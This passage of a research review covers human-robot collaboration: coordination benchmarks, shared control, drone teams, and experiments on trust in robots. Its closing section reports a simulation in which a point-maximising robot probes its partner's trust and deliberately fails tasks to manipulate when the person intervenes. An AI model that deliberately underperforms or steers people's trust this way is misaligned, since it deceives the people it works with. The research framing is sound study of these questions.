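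A different approach is for the agent to work out its partner's strategy during play. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an agent that does this and scored higher than two other agents in a study that recruited 119 people. The researchers slowed all the agents to human speed, so the higher scores did not come from acting faster than people can.

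### Language models in simulated households

Meta's *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 100,000 household tasks for a person and a robot, set in 60 simulated houses with 5,819 different objects. The researchers used a language model to write the tasks and ran them in the simulator to reject impossible ones, such as clearing a living room in a house without one. They estimate that about 83% of the automatically written tasks and their scoring rules are correct. People checked the 2,000 tasks used for validation and testing.

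In some tasks the order of steps matters. For example, the team has to clear the candles from the table before bringing the plates. In others the robot cannot do every step, such as when it can carry dishes but only the person can wash them.

Language models acted as planners, choosing the next action for the robot and a simulated person. When one planner controlled both, a task took 2,298 steps on average. When each had its own planner, it took 3,295, which was slower than the 2,519 steps a single agent needed alone. The partners repeated each other's finished work, moved objects unrelated to the task, and lost track of which steps were complete.

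Chang and colleagues report that people completed 93% of the tasks and planners only 30%. This comparison makes the planners look worse at planning than they are, because the robot in those planner tests also misidentified objects and failed to grasp them. With perfect perception and movement, the planners completed 73%. About two-thirds of the gap therefore has little to do with planning or teamwork.

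A test with 129 people is more informative about teamwork. Some worked alone, some in pairs with one person controlling the robot, and some with a robot controlled by a language model.

| Team | Tasks completed | Steps | Share of work done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and large planner | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and small planner trained on the tasks | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

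Adding a second person cut the number of steps by 22%, while adding a robot partner increased it by 13% or 40%, depending on the planner. The robots did much less of the work. Duplicated work was probably not the main cause of the extra steps, because only 12–13% of actions in the human–robot teams were unnecessary, compared with 15% in the human pairs. People still completed nearly all the tasks because they made up for the robot's mistakes.

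Li, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons step by step before it answers, completed more tasks than the older GPT-4o and Llama models. All the models misjudged space, for example by trying to pick up a sushi mat from too far away. Li and colleagues defined two of the measures differently from Meta, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Meta's.

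*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto et al., 2026) tested four planners on 1,000 PARTNR tasks, again with perfect perception and movement. The best result, 83.6%, came from DeepSeek V3.2 when it could see what its partner was doing whenever they were in the same room. This cut its unnecessary work from 38% to 28%. Sharing object locations made little difference to the stronger planners' success, but it shortened the tasks by about a quarter for two of them.

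Szlatincsán and colleagues also told the planners to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own. This lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, in one case from 82% to 75%. The planners seem to have left jobs undone because they wrongly predicted that the partner would do them. Zhang and colleagues' agent did benefit from prediction, but it had learned to predict over billions of steps of practice, while the planners had to guess.

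Neither of these later studies paired the planners with real people, so it is unknown whether a newer model would save a person time in PARTNR. The four planners were also weaker than the best models available in late 2026, but a stronger general model may not be enough. *Heave-Ho* (2026) compares planners for teams of humanoid robots that carry furniture and hand down boxes from a truck. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no training on the tasks, failed far more often than a small model trained on them, though those teams included no people.

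### Whether the rankings hold with real people

The agents that did best with simulated partners have often also done best with people, as in the studies by Carroll and colleagues, Strouse and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues.

Jha and colleagues' results are the exception. Their agent beat E3T, a method that makes the practice partner partly random, in simulation, but E3T scored higher with 80 real people. Those people still rated Jha and colleagues' agent better and collided with it less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent follows its partner even when the partner has a poor plan, which makes it pleasant to work with but lowers its score. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their agent with E3T, so they have not shown that it would do better.

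In PARTNR, a large planner and a small one needed almost the same number of steps with a simulated person (3,295 and 3,229), but with real people the small planner needed 19% fewer than the large one. It also responded 8.6 times faster, which matters when a person is waiting or has already moved on.

Scores also tend to fall when people take part. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that agents generally scored lower with people than with each other, and attributes this to differences in how much Overcooked the 40 participants had played. The recordings used to train the stand-ins may not fully reflect such differences. Carroll and colleagues, for example, discarded very poor games before training their stand-in, so it represents players who were already coordinating reasonably well.

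*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) presents better stand-ins for human players of the card game Hanabi. They closely match a large set of human games on several measures of playing style. But a stand-in can match how people play with each other and still react differently from people to a robot that behaves oddly.

Language models are not yet a safe substitute for people either. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) tested whether they could reproduce how often people rely on an AI system's answers in different subject areas. The best of three models misjudged how much reliance changed between subject areas by 8.3 percentage points, and the paper concludes that these models cannot replace measurements with people.

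*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that direct checks of the rankings remain rare, and describes a planned study in which 100 people will play with four kinds of agent to test whether the simulated order holds. Until there are more such studies, simulation is a reasonable way to discard bad agents but a weak basis for choosing between two good ones.

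### What the simulations leave out

A collision in Overcooked delays players by a step or two, but a collision with a real robot arm can break a wrist. People working beside one therefore keep their distance, hesitate and watch the arm instead of their work. A robot that does well with a bold player may do badly with a cautious worker. Simulated partners also do not get tired, and human players risk at most a small bonus payment.

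Most of the games also have only two players. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes a study in which some teams had two people and one agent. Those teams are closer to a rescue team, where a robot may have to follow two people who disagree.

The largest omission may be the time partners have to adapt to each other. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from one game to the next as they worked out a shared strategy. Jha and colleagues' sessions lasted about half an hour, but people who work beside the same robot for months have far longer to adapt. An agent that always goes clockwise is a poor partner in a half-hour session, but a worker who sees it every day could learn to go clockwise too.

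## Laboratory experiments on coordination and shared control

A person next to a real robot arm has to work out where the arm is going and whether it is safe to reach past it. In a laboratory, researchers can time those decisions and change one thing about the robot while keeping everything else the same.

### Making tea with a robot

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked 18 people to prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the person collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. For two of the four orders in each round, people had to work out which cup came next from the movement of the arm.

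Each person worked with three versions of the robot. One moved legibly, one moved predictably, and the third used functional motion, which reaches the cup without hitting anything but may twist and turn on the way. All the movements took the same time. The researchers chose the least legible functional path from a small set, so this version represents a bad case more than a typical one.

The researchers measured coordination time, from the moment the robot started moving until the person named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. They also measured total task time, which ended when the last ingredient was on the tray. The most important test was the third order, in which the cups stood close together and far from the robot.

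In that test, coordination time was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either of these. In the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the legibility formula implies.

Total task time fell for 15 people, but the average difference between legible and predictable motion was not statistically significant. Videos showed that some people started collecting the right ingredients early, then hesitated and looked back at the arm to check. They might stop checking after a week with the same robot, but the experiment was too short to test this.

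One man noticed that the cups came in the same order every round. He then recognised the next cup almost at once, even though the robot was using functional motion. Legible motion may therefore add little in a team with a fixed routine.

People tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, even though they had already seen the predictable motion in the practice round. Some described the direct path as inefficient or said that it first went towards the wrong cup, which it did not. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were confusing motion they would have expected with motion that was easy to work with. They therefore asked 16 people online to imagine how the arm would move and then pick the video that matched. These people did not have to guess the robot's goal, and they chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. When people say on a questionnaire that a robot is predictable,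 they may mean only that it was easy to work with.

Some participants leaned away from the functional arm or said it had "tricked" them, but most kept working while it moved. Dragan and colleagues suggest that people may trust a robot too much in a laboratory, where they assume somebody has made it safe.

### Idle time and cross-training

Coordination time suits tasks in which the person has to guess a goal. To measure fluency more generally, researchers time how long the person waits, how long the robot waits and how long both move at once. These measures depend on the task. In the tea study, for example, the robot took longer over its part than people did over theirs, so the time both spent moving was the time the person needed.

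Shah, Williams and Breazeal (2011) tested Chaski, a program that schedules a robot's actions to minimise its human partner's waiting time. People built structures from blocks with a robot that either ran Chaski or waited for a spoken command before each step, and they spent less time idle with Chaski. However, a robot that needs a command for every step is a weak baseline, and idle time was the same quantity Chaski was designed to minimise. Low idle time also isn't always good, since a person who is constantly correcting the robot's mistakes is never idle.

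Waiting often happens because one partner does not know what the other will do. In an experiment with 36 people, researchers at MIT tested cross-training, in which partners swap jobs during practice, as a remedy. Each person placed screws in three positions, and an industrial robot called Abbie drilled them. Some people wanted Abbie to drill each screw at once, while others wanted to place all the screws first. The researchers started each person with a robot that did the opposite of what they wanted.

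The cross-training group practised in a virtual workshop, alternating between placing the screws and drilling. The other group always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Afterwards, the drilling actions that people chose matched the robot's plan 96% of the time in the cross-training group and 75% in the other. Both groups then did the job with the real robot. An analyst who did not know which group each person was in used video to measure how long people waited and how long they and the robot moved at the same time.

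| Average time | Cross-training | Rating the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Both moving at once | 5.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Person waiting | 7.2 s | 10.2 s |
| Robot waiting | 4.6 s | 9.2 s |

These waiting times cover only the 20 people who wanted to place one screw while Abbie, the robot, drilled the previous one, because someone who prefers to take turns will wait a lot even with a perfect partner. People who had cross-trained waited 29% less than the other group. The published figure of 41% is actually how much longer the other group waited.

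Some people in the rating group waited because they were unsure what the robot, Abbie, would do next, and others because it had learned the wrong order. Cross-training probably helped with both problems, but the experiment cannot show that swapping roles was the reason, because people who took over the drilling also showed the robot exactly when to drill. From a "bad" rating, it could learn only that something was wrong. To test whether swapping roles mattered, the researchers would have needed another group that demonstrated the drilling without seeing the robot place screws. They also did not compare completion times, because these depended too much on the order each person preferred.

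### Faster help that people do not always prefer

In the tea and drilling tasks, each partner controlled its own movements. When a person and a robot steer the same arm, the person may experience useful help as interference.

Whether people welcome strong help depends partly on the task. Dragan and Srinivasa had people steer their robot HERB to grasp objects from a table, with timid or aggressive assistance. All participants preferred aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot was heading for the right object.

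In earlier studies, people who finished faster had usually been more satisfied, even if they had less control. Javdani and colleagues expected a similar result when they compared hindsight optimization with blending. Their ten participants did finish faster and use the controls less with hindsight optimization, but they disagreed about which method they preferred. Several described a trade-off between speed and control.

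This trade-off arises because hindsight optimization moves the arm before the person has shown which object they want. Moving early saves time, but the person sees the arm make a movement they did not ask for.

One participant learned to use this by never pushing the arm towards the objects, which all lay in roughly the same direction, and only correcting its path towards the right one. Another said that the method took more practice but was then "a little faster". Some thought that they might come to prefer it once they understood it better, which a single short session cannot test. In later experiments where people and robots worked side by side, hindsight optimization reduced people's idle time and the number of collisions.

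With recent robots, the software can attempt the whole task, and the person steps in when the software fails. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined a gamepad with a vision-language-action model. Fourteen people used the system in simulation to put cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen also used a real arm, watching it through a webcam, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The participants did not know which method was active.

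The robot acted alone whenever the person let go of the controls. The methods differed in what happened when the person used them:

- With equal blending, the person and the robot each had half the control.
- With agreement-based blending, the robot had nearly full control when both commanded the same direction, half when the directions were at right angles, and almost none when they were opposite.
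- With takeover, the person had full control. This is traded control, although Zhou and colleagues group it with the other two.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success on real arm | Workload on real arm (0–100) | First choice on real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 54 | 0 people |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 39 | 4 people |
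| Agreement-based blending | 75.0% | 67.2% | 41 | 3 people |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 36 | 6 people |

The robot nearly always failed these tasks on its own, which left a lot of room for improvement, so the comparison with manual control is more useful. On the real arm, all three methods significantly increased success, and people used the controls less than half the time.

In simulation, equal blending was no better than manual control. One task required the person to keep moving in the opposite direction to the robot. If the person pushes left at full speed while the robot moves right at full speed, an equal blend keeps the arm still. Under the other two methods, the robot then gives way to the person.

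On the real arm, takeover had the highest success rate and was also the most popular method. It gives people complete control as soon as they touch the gamepad, and they may mind the robot's help less when they can switch it off instantly. But only 13 people voted, and in simulation agreement-based blending got one more vote than takeover.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the system with a person with quadriplegia, who succeeded at least as often with it as with manual control and finished sooner. They cite an earlier study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some preferred to keep control even if it meant performing worse. People who use a robot arm every day may value doing a task themselves, which completion time does not measure.

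Robots can also help with small, precise movements. In an experiment with 16 people, corrective software improved success at threading nuts, meshing gears and inserting pegs. Researchers had trained the software in simulation with a simple imitation of a human operator, based on less than five minutes of recordings, but it still worked with real people and a real robot.

### People adapt to the robot's help

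The participant who stopped pushing the arm in one direction had adapted to the robot. Other experiments have examined such changes directly. In a computer game about popping bubbles, people said they changed their strategy when the amount of help changed, and their recorded inputs confirmed this. In a study outside the laboratory, people used a robot to reach for a cup while its "assistance" pulled it away from the goal. They compensated and picked up the cup anyway.

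Adaptation makes controllers harder to compare, because a high success rate may mean that the robot's help is good or that people have learned to counteract it. Researchers can tell these apart by recording the person's commands as well as the result, as in the bubble game.

People's preferences may also change. Eight of the 36 people in the drilling experiment changed their preferred order during training. A robot that learns from its partner may therefore learn a preference that its own behaviour helped to create.

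In the test by Nikolaidis and colleagues, mutual adaptation did better than having the robot follow the person. But the robot knew which goal was better, so the result shows only that enough people followed the robot. A harder test would give the person and the robot different information, so that each was sometimes right, and measure how often they settled on the better plan.

### A drone team with a software pilot

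In most shared-control experiments, one person works with one robot. Cooke, McNeese and their colleagues have for many years studied teams of three teammates who fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls height and speed, and the photographer operates the camera (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016, *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*).

To get a good photograph, the navigator, pilot and photographer have to exchange information in the right order by text message. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target. The pilot and the photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer then reports whether the picture is good. Each mission lasts 40 minutes.

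The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a software pilot for this task. It used about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and could handle misspelt messages. In 120 test runs with simple programs as teammates, it scored 889 points, compared with an average of 767 for human pilots.

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, then compared three kinds of team. In each, two participants served as navigator and photographer, and the pilot was either the software, another participant or a highly trained researcher. Ten teams of each kind flew five missions.

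The software pilot scored high when its teammates were simple programs, but when they were people, its teams scored about the same as teams with three ordinary participants and lower than teams with a trained researcher. The teams with the software pilot and people also photographed targets less efficiently than the other two kinds of team.

The messages help to explain this. People in the all-human teams volunteered information more often than they asked for it, while people in the teams with the software pilot did the opposite. The software did not send its partners the information they needed unprompted, so they had to notice that it was missing and ask for it. A photographer who has to ask for the height just before reaching the target may miss the picture, even if the pilot is flying perfectly.

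Teams with the software pilot also timed their messages in a rigid pattern, while teams of ordinary participants had hardly any pattern. Teams with the trained researcher were in between, so they had a routine that they could adjust when something went wrong.

However, the software may not have caused the whole difference. In an earlier experiment, every pilot was a human participant, but the researchers told the navigators and photographers on some teams that their pilot was a computer. These teams planned less and photographed targets less efficiently, although they liked the pilot more and reported less workload. Teams might therefore perform worse with a program that behaved exactly like a human pilot if they knew it was a program.

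Practice can improve communication. In a further experiment, teams flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart, with a person secretly playing the software pilot. Over time, team members volunteered more information and asked for less. They also overcame more equipment faults, but fewer failures of the supposed software pilot.

In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate in a Dynamic Task Environment*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues compared pairs of people with human–AI pairs in the same drone task. Under degraded conditions, trust and the amount of information teammates volunteered both rose in the human pairs and fell in the human–AI pairs. If this also happens outside the laboratory, people and machines will share less information when a fault makes sharing most useful.

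### A robot navigator in a rescue team

The drone experiments could not separate the effect of having a software pilot from that of its poor communication. Spenceley and Mehta (2026), in *When robots reshape teams*, avoided this problem by giving a human and a robot the same advice to pass on. Two participants searched a virtual building for victims, one as mission commander and the other as safety officer. A navigator gave them directions only when asked.

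The navigator was either a researcher posing as a participant or a robot that another researcher secretly controlled. Both gave the same information. Every team worked with both in three-minute searches. The paper gives the number of teams as 21 in one place and 22 in another.

Teams found an average of 4.7 victims with the human navigator and 4.2 with the robot. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few teams, a real loss of half a victim per search could easily go undetected. Neither mission commanders nor safety officers reported a higher workload with the robot. Mission commanders trusted the robot navigator less than the human one, while safety officers, who had little contact with the navigator, showed no significant difference in trust.

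The clearest difference was in how long teams stopped to discuss what to do next, which was about 6 seconds per search with the robot and 1 second with the human. The robot's instructions were recorded in advance, so people may have reacted to how it spoke as well as to its being a robot. Six seconds is about 3% of a three-minute search, but longer pauses could matter more in a real fire.

Spenceley and Mehta also recorded the two participants' brain activity, and report that their signals were slightly more synchronised with each other when they worked with the robot, with the average on one broad measure rising from 0.373 to 0.382. They compared many places on the scalp and several frequency bands without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Teams with more synchronised signals also found fewer victims, so it is hard to treat synchrony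 as a sign of good teamwork. The number of victims found and the length of the pauses are more useful evidence for designing rescue teams.

### Small groups and short sessions

In the tea study, the cups and the duration of the movement stayed the same while the arm's path changed, so the path accounts for the faster recognition. Of the 18 participants, 17 changed in the same direction, so even this small sample showed the effect clearly.

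Most comparisons of controllers are less clear, and many have fewer participants. In the review by Hagenow and colleagues, 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, and the rest had a median of 10. Some small studies recruited experts such as surgeons, who are hard to find in large numbers but have the skills the robot is meant to support.

A small study that finds no difference between two controllers is weak evidence that they are equally good. Suppose a new controller saves people 6 seconds on average, and the savings vary between people with a standard deviation of 6 seconds. If ten people try both controllers, the experiment has about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If the average saving is only 3 seconds, the chance falls to about 30%, and researchers would need 34 people to raise it to 80% again.

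Researchers could combine the results of small studies if the studies used the same tasks and measures. The most common measure in the review was the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire that Zhou and colleagues also used. Other studies measured success, time, effort or tracking error, and many used measures invented for their own task. This makes it hard to compare, for example, a surgical robot that reduces tracking error with a wheelchair arm that reduces effort.

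The sessions are also short. Most of the experiments that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed took less than an hour. *User-customizable Shared Control* (2024) reports an exception in which 12 people used a robot arm to play a buzz-wire game in four sessions over two weeks. Longer studies could show whether people stop looking back at a legible arm, or come to prefer a controller that seemed intrusive on the first day.

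Problems may also appear only after months of use. Hagenow and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes good coffee but bad tea. Its owner might gradually drink more coffee, which would raise the robot's success rate even though it had not learned to make tea and the owner was no longer getting the drink they originally wanted.

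## Experiments on trust in robots

Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to infer it from things they can record, mostly questionnaires, acts of reliance, gaze and movement. These measures can give different results for the same person. Reliance also depends on more than trust. For example, an owner who drinks more coffee relies on a coffee-making robot more often, but does not necessarily trust it more.

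### How researchers measure trust

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked people four questions, such as how far they could count on the robot to do its job, and averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. Webb and Hunt warn that people define the words in trust questionnaires differently and find some of the questions ambiguous. Researchers usually ask at the end of a task, and Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, point out that this does not show how trust changed during the task. The answers may also depend too much on the first or last thing that happened.

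Reliance is easier to record during the task. Researchers can count how often people give the robot a job or step in to stop it. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette (2026) had people bet on the robot. But reliance also depends on how bad a failure would be. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As it reaches for each object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The team scores points as follows.

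| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of success needed to break even | 0% | 67% | 75% |

The last row follows from the other three. Someone who thinks the robot succeeds 70% of the time should let it take the can but not the glass. Everyone should let it take the bottles, so a researcher who watched only the bottles would learn very little about trust.

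Gaze is harder to interpret. Webb and Hunt cite research in which people looked around more to check on a robot after it had failed. They also note that long looks at one spot can accompany either confidence or uncertainty, so researchers need other evidence to tell which.

Webb and Hunt describe an experiment by their own group in which 22 people each searched a space of about 200 square metres with two wheeled robots while an ultrasound system tracked all three. Changes in people's trust scores correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. In one condition the researchers interrupted communication with the robots, and a participant said afterwards, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." The correlation could arise because losing trust made people move less in step with the robot, or because moving out of step reduced their trust.

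Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports that the paths people took in virtual evacuations often conflicted with what they said they had done. Some set off towards the robot's exit, then changed their minds and followed a crowd. Reliance matters most for safety, because a person who follows a robot despite distrusting it ends up in the same place as one who follows it out of trust. Questionnaires are more useful for finding out why people followed the robot.

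### A robot guide in a staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would rely on a robot that had just guided them badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher controlled, to a meeting room. In the poor-guidance version, the robot first led people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

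While each volunteer was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The door they had used to enter the building was in the other direction and had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost. Thirteen people are too few to show that everyone would do this. Even if one person in five would refuse, all 13 would still follow about one time in eighteen. But the result rules out the researchers' expectation that most people would ignore a robot that had performed badly.

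The rest of the 42 volunteers took part in small follow-up tests. Computerworld reported that five people followed the robot even though they had seen it break down. In another test, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Two people went towards the room, and most of the group did not take the safe way out. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the only way the researchers found to persuade people not to follow the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself.

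The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure for people under time pressure. They also considered that the volunteers may have known they were safe, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. In those cases, following it would not have been overtrust. A volunteer might also have reasoned that a robot that was bad at finding meeting rooms could still identify an exit clear of fire.

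Wagner describes a virtual experiment in which people behaved very differently. A robot led participants to a meeting room, sometimes making mistakes on the way, and then an emergency began. Either one robot offered to lead them the whole way out, or several robots stood along the route and pointed. In some versions, a crowd ran in the opposite direction. The table shows how many people followed the robots.

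| | One robot leads | Several robots point |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

In the staged fire, 100% of participants in the smoky hallway followed the robot, which also pointed instead of leading. In the closest comparison, where there was no crowd and the pointing robots had made an earlier mistake, 19% followed. *The Development of Overtrust*, a 2021 study, suggests that people who feel in danger may depend more on the robot and be more willing to hand over responsibility. Participants may instead have followed because they felt safe in a university building and had nothing to lose.

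In virtual experiments, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot instead of the crowd if it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. An uninformative explanation increases reliance equally whether the robot is right or wrong.

### Trusting a robot that guesses

People in the staged fire had seen the robot's mistakes, whereas *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examined what people do when they cannot tell how reliable a robot is. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember how it had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a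 missile.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory changed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In a second experiment, 423 people online changed their answer 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot had told them it could be wrong. In the laboratory, it made no significant difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

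Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people strongly overtrust unreliable AI. The participants did trust the robot more than its accuracy justified, but they had little chance of noticing, because nobody told them which answers were right. Over the 12 trials, someone with 72% accuracy would disagree about 4 times with a robot that was right 90% of the time. The random robot disagreed about 6 times, and few people would notice the difference. The experiment is better evidence that people give an unfamiliar robot the benefit of the doubt than that they ignore signs of failure.

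### Why the timing of failures matters

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) made a robot less reliable at different points in a run and let people switch between levels of autonomy. Drops in reliability affected people's trust, when and how often they switched, and how well they thought they had performed. Chen and colleagues report that Desai's experiments found much lower trust after early failures than after late ones.

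How researchers measure trust can change this result. Suppose trust is scored from 1 to 7 and starts at 4. Each success raises the score by a fifth of its distance from 7, and each failure lowers it by three-tenths of its distance from 1. The robot does five jobs and fails at one of them.

| | After job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Job 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails first | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
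| Fails last | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

Averaged over the run, trust is lower when the robot fails first, because the failure then affects all five scores instead of only the last one. A questionnaire given only at the end would show lower trust when the robot fails last, which supports Desai and colleagues' case for measuring trust during the task. Early failures can therefore do more harm over a whole shift without doing more harm to the decision somebody makes at the end of it.

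In the made-up example, a failure changes trust by the same rule whenever it happens, but real people may give more weight to first impressions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the same success raised trust more when it came early. This effect was clearest when people worked with the real robot and it picked up the can or the glass. An engineer who wants new users to judge a robot accurately should therefore not begin with a demonstration that always works.

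### Apologies, explanations and promises

After an error, a robot can apologise, deny responsibility, explain what happened or promise to do better. Webb and Hunt summarise a review of experiments on these strategies, in which no strategy was best. Apologies worked better soon after the error, explanations worked less well when the error was severe, and promises had inconsistent effects.

The effect also wears off as errors accumulate. In 2023, Esterwood and Robert tested all four strategies over repeated failures. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports that none of them fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three violations. Kalluri also cites Esterwood and Robert's finding that apologies work better when people think the robot can feel emotion, while explanations work better when people think it acts intentionally.

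A robot can also regain trust without saying anything. Violette found that people's view of a robot's reliability recovered when they saw it succeed again. A success straight after a failure had the same effect as one with no failure before it. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) report in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* that people's opinion of a robot also depends on the type and order of its failures and on whether it shows awareness of them.

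Most of this research treats a return to the old level of trust as success, which is right only if the robot is reliable enough to justify that level. An apology does harm if it makes people forget that the robot drops one box in three. Holbrook and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot reacted to its own obvious error with humanlike emotion. People found it more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no error.

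A good explanation of a robot's failure would help people predict the next one. If a robot says it drops boxes when their handles are wet, its partner has a reason to take the wet ones. To test this, researchers should check whether people rely on the robot less for wet boxes and more for dry ones. An average trust score could stay the same because these two changes could cancel out.

### What the pooled experiments show

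Researchers have used meta-analysis to find out which factors matter most for trust. The first meta-analysis on robots, from 2011, drew 69 correlations from only 10 studies, and they averaged 0.26. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) expanded on it. Kalluri gives the 2021 results as follows. The last column shows each correlation squared, which is the share of the variation in trust it accounts for.

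| Factor | Correlation with trust | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.60 | 36% |
| Robot's other attributes, such as transparency | 0.45 | 20% |
| Person's ability | 0.27 | 7% |
| Team | 0.27 | 7% |
| Person's characteristics, such as a general tendency to trust | 0.22 | 5% |
| Task | 0.17 | 3% |

The robot's performance matters most for trust. It also has the most evidence, with 66 studies compared with only 8 of team factors. A newer review, *A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction*, instead examines how people make themselves vulnerable to a robot. Overall, the factors it covers had a positive effect on trust.

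Desai and colleagues' 2012 experiment seems to conflict with the ranking, because participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. One possible reason is that they shared control of the robot, so they may have blamed or credited themselves for results that an onlooker would attribute to the robot.

A correlation also depends on how much each factor varies. If an experiment compares a robot that works 95% of the time with one that works half the time, reliability will account for much of the difference in trust. In a factory where every robot works 95% of the time, differences between workers will matter more. A manager therefore cannot use the table to decide whether to focus on improving the robots or training the staff. The table also ranks factors by how strongly they correlate with trust, and some of them, such as a friendly manner, could raise trust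 without making it more accurate.

### A robot that plans around trust

Chen and colleagues had their table-clearing robot estimate its partner's trust. They treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, as in shared control, but the hidden variable is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, instead of their goal. The robot observes whether the person steps in and updates the probability of each trust level. It also predicts how trust will change if it succeeds, fails or the person steps in.

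The researchers showed videos of the robot to 222 people online, who decided whether to step in and rated their trust after each object. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, especially when it was already high. People stepped in less often when they trusted the robot, particularly for the glass. A model that included trust predicted their decisions slightly better than one that didn't, but this is weak support for including trust because that model also had more parameters to fit to the data.

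The stronger test was using the model to choose the robot's actions. A robot that ignores trust reaches for the glass first because it is worth the most points, and nervous partners stop it. The trust-aware robot starts with the three bottles and leaves the glass until last. Both robots always succeeded in these tests, so the team lost points every time a person stepped in.

In an online experiment with 201 people, the trust-aware robot's partners stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In an experiment with 20 people and a real robot, its partners never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The trust-aware robot's partners scored significantly more points in both experiments.

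Average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the trust-aware robot and the other one. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some people let the other robot take the glass at the start, and its early success raised their trust sharply. The trust-aware robot still did better because it reached for the glass when trust was high enough.

### More trust or more points

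Chen and colleagues used their model to simulate a robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten. Letting this robot try to pick it up is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should always step in. The researchers also let the robot fail on purpose and cut the value of a bottle to 0.3 points.

The robot that maximises points reaches for the can first, to test how much its partner trusts it. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for high and low trust, and a person lets it take the can 80% of the time when their trust is high and 10% when it is low, being allowed to take the can raises the probability of high trust to 89%. The robot then deliberately fails with the bottles, so that its partner will step in when it reaches for the glass. If the person takes the can themselves, their trust is already low and the robot doesn't need to fail.

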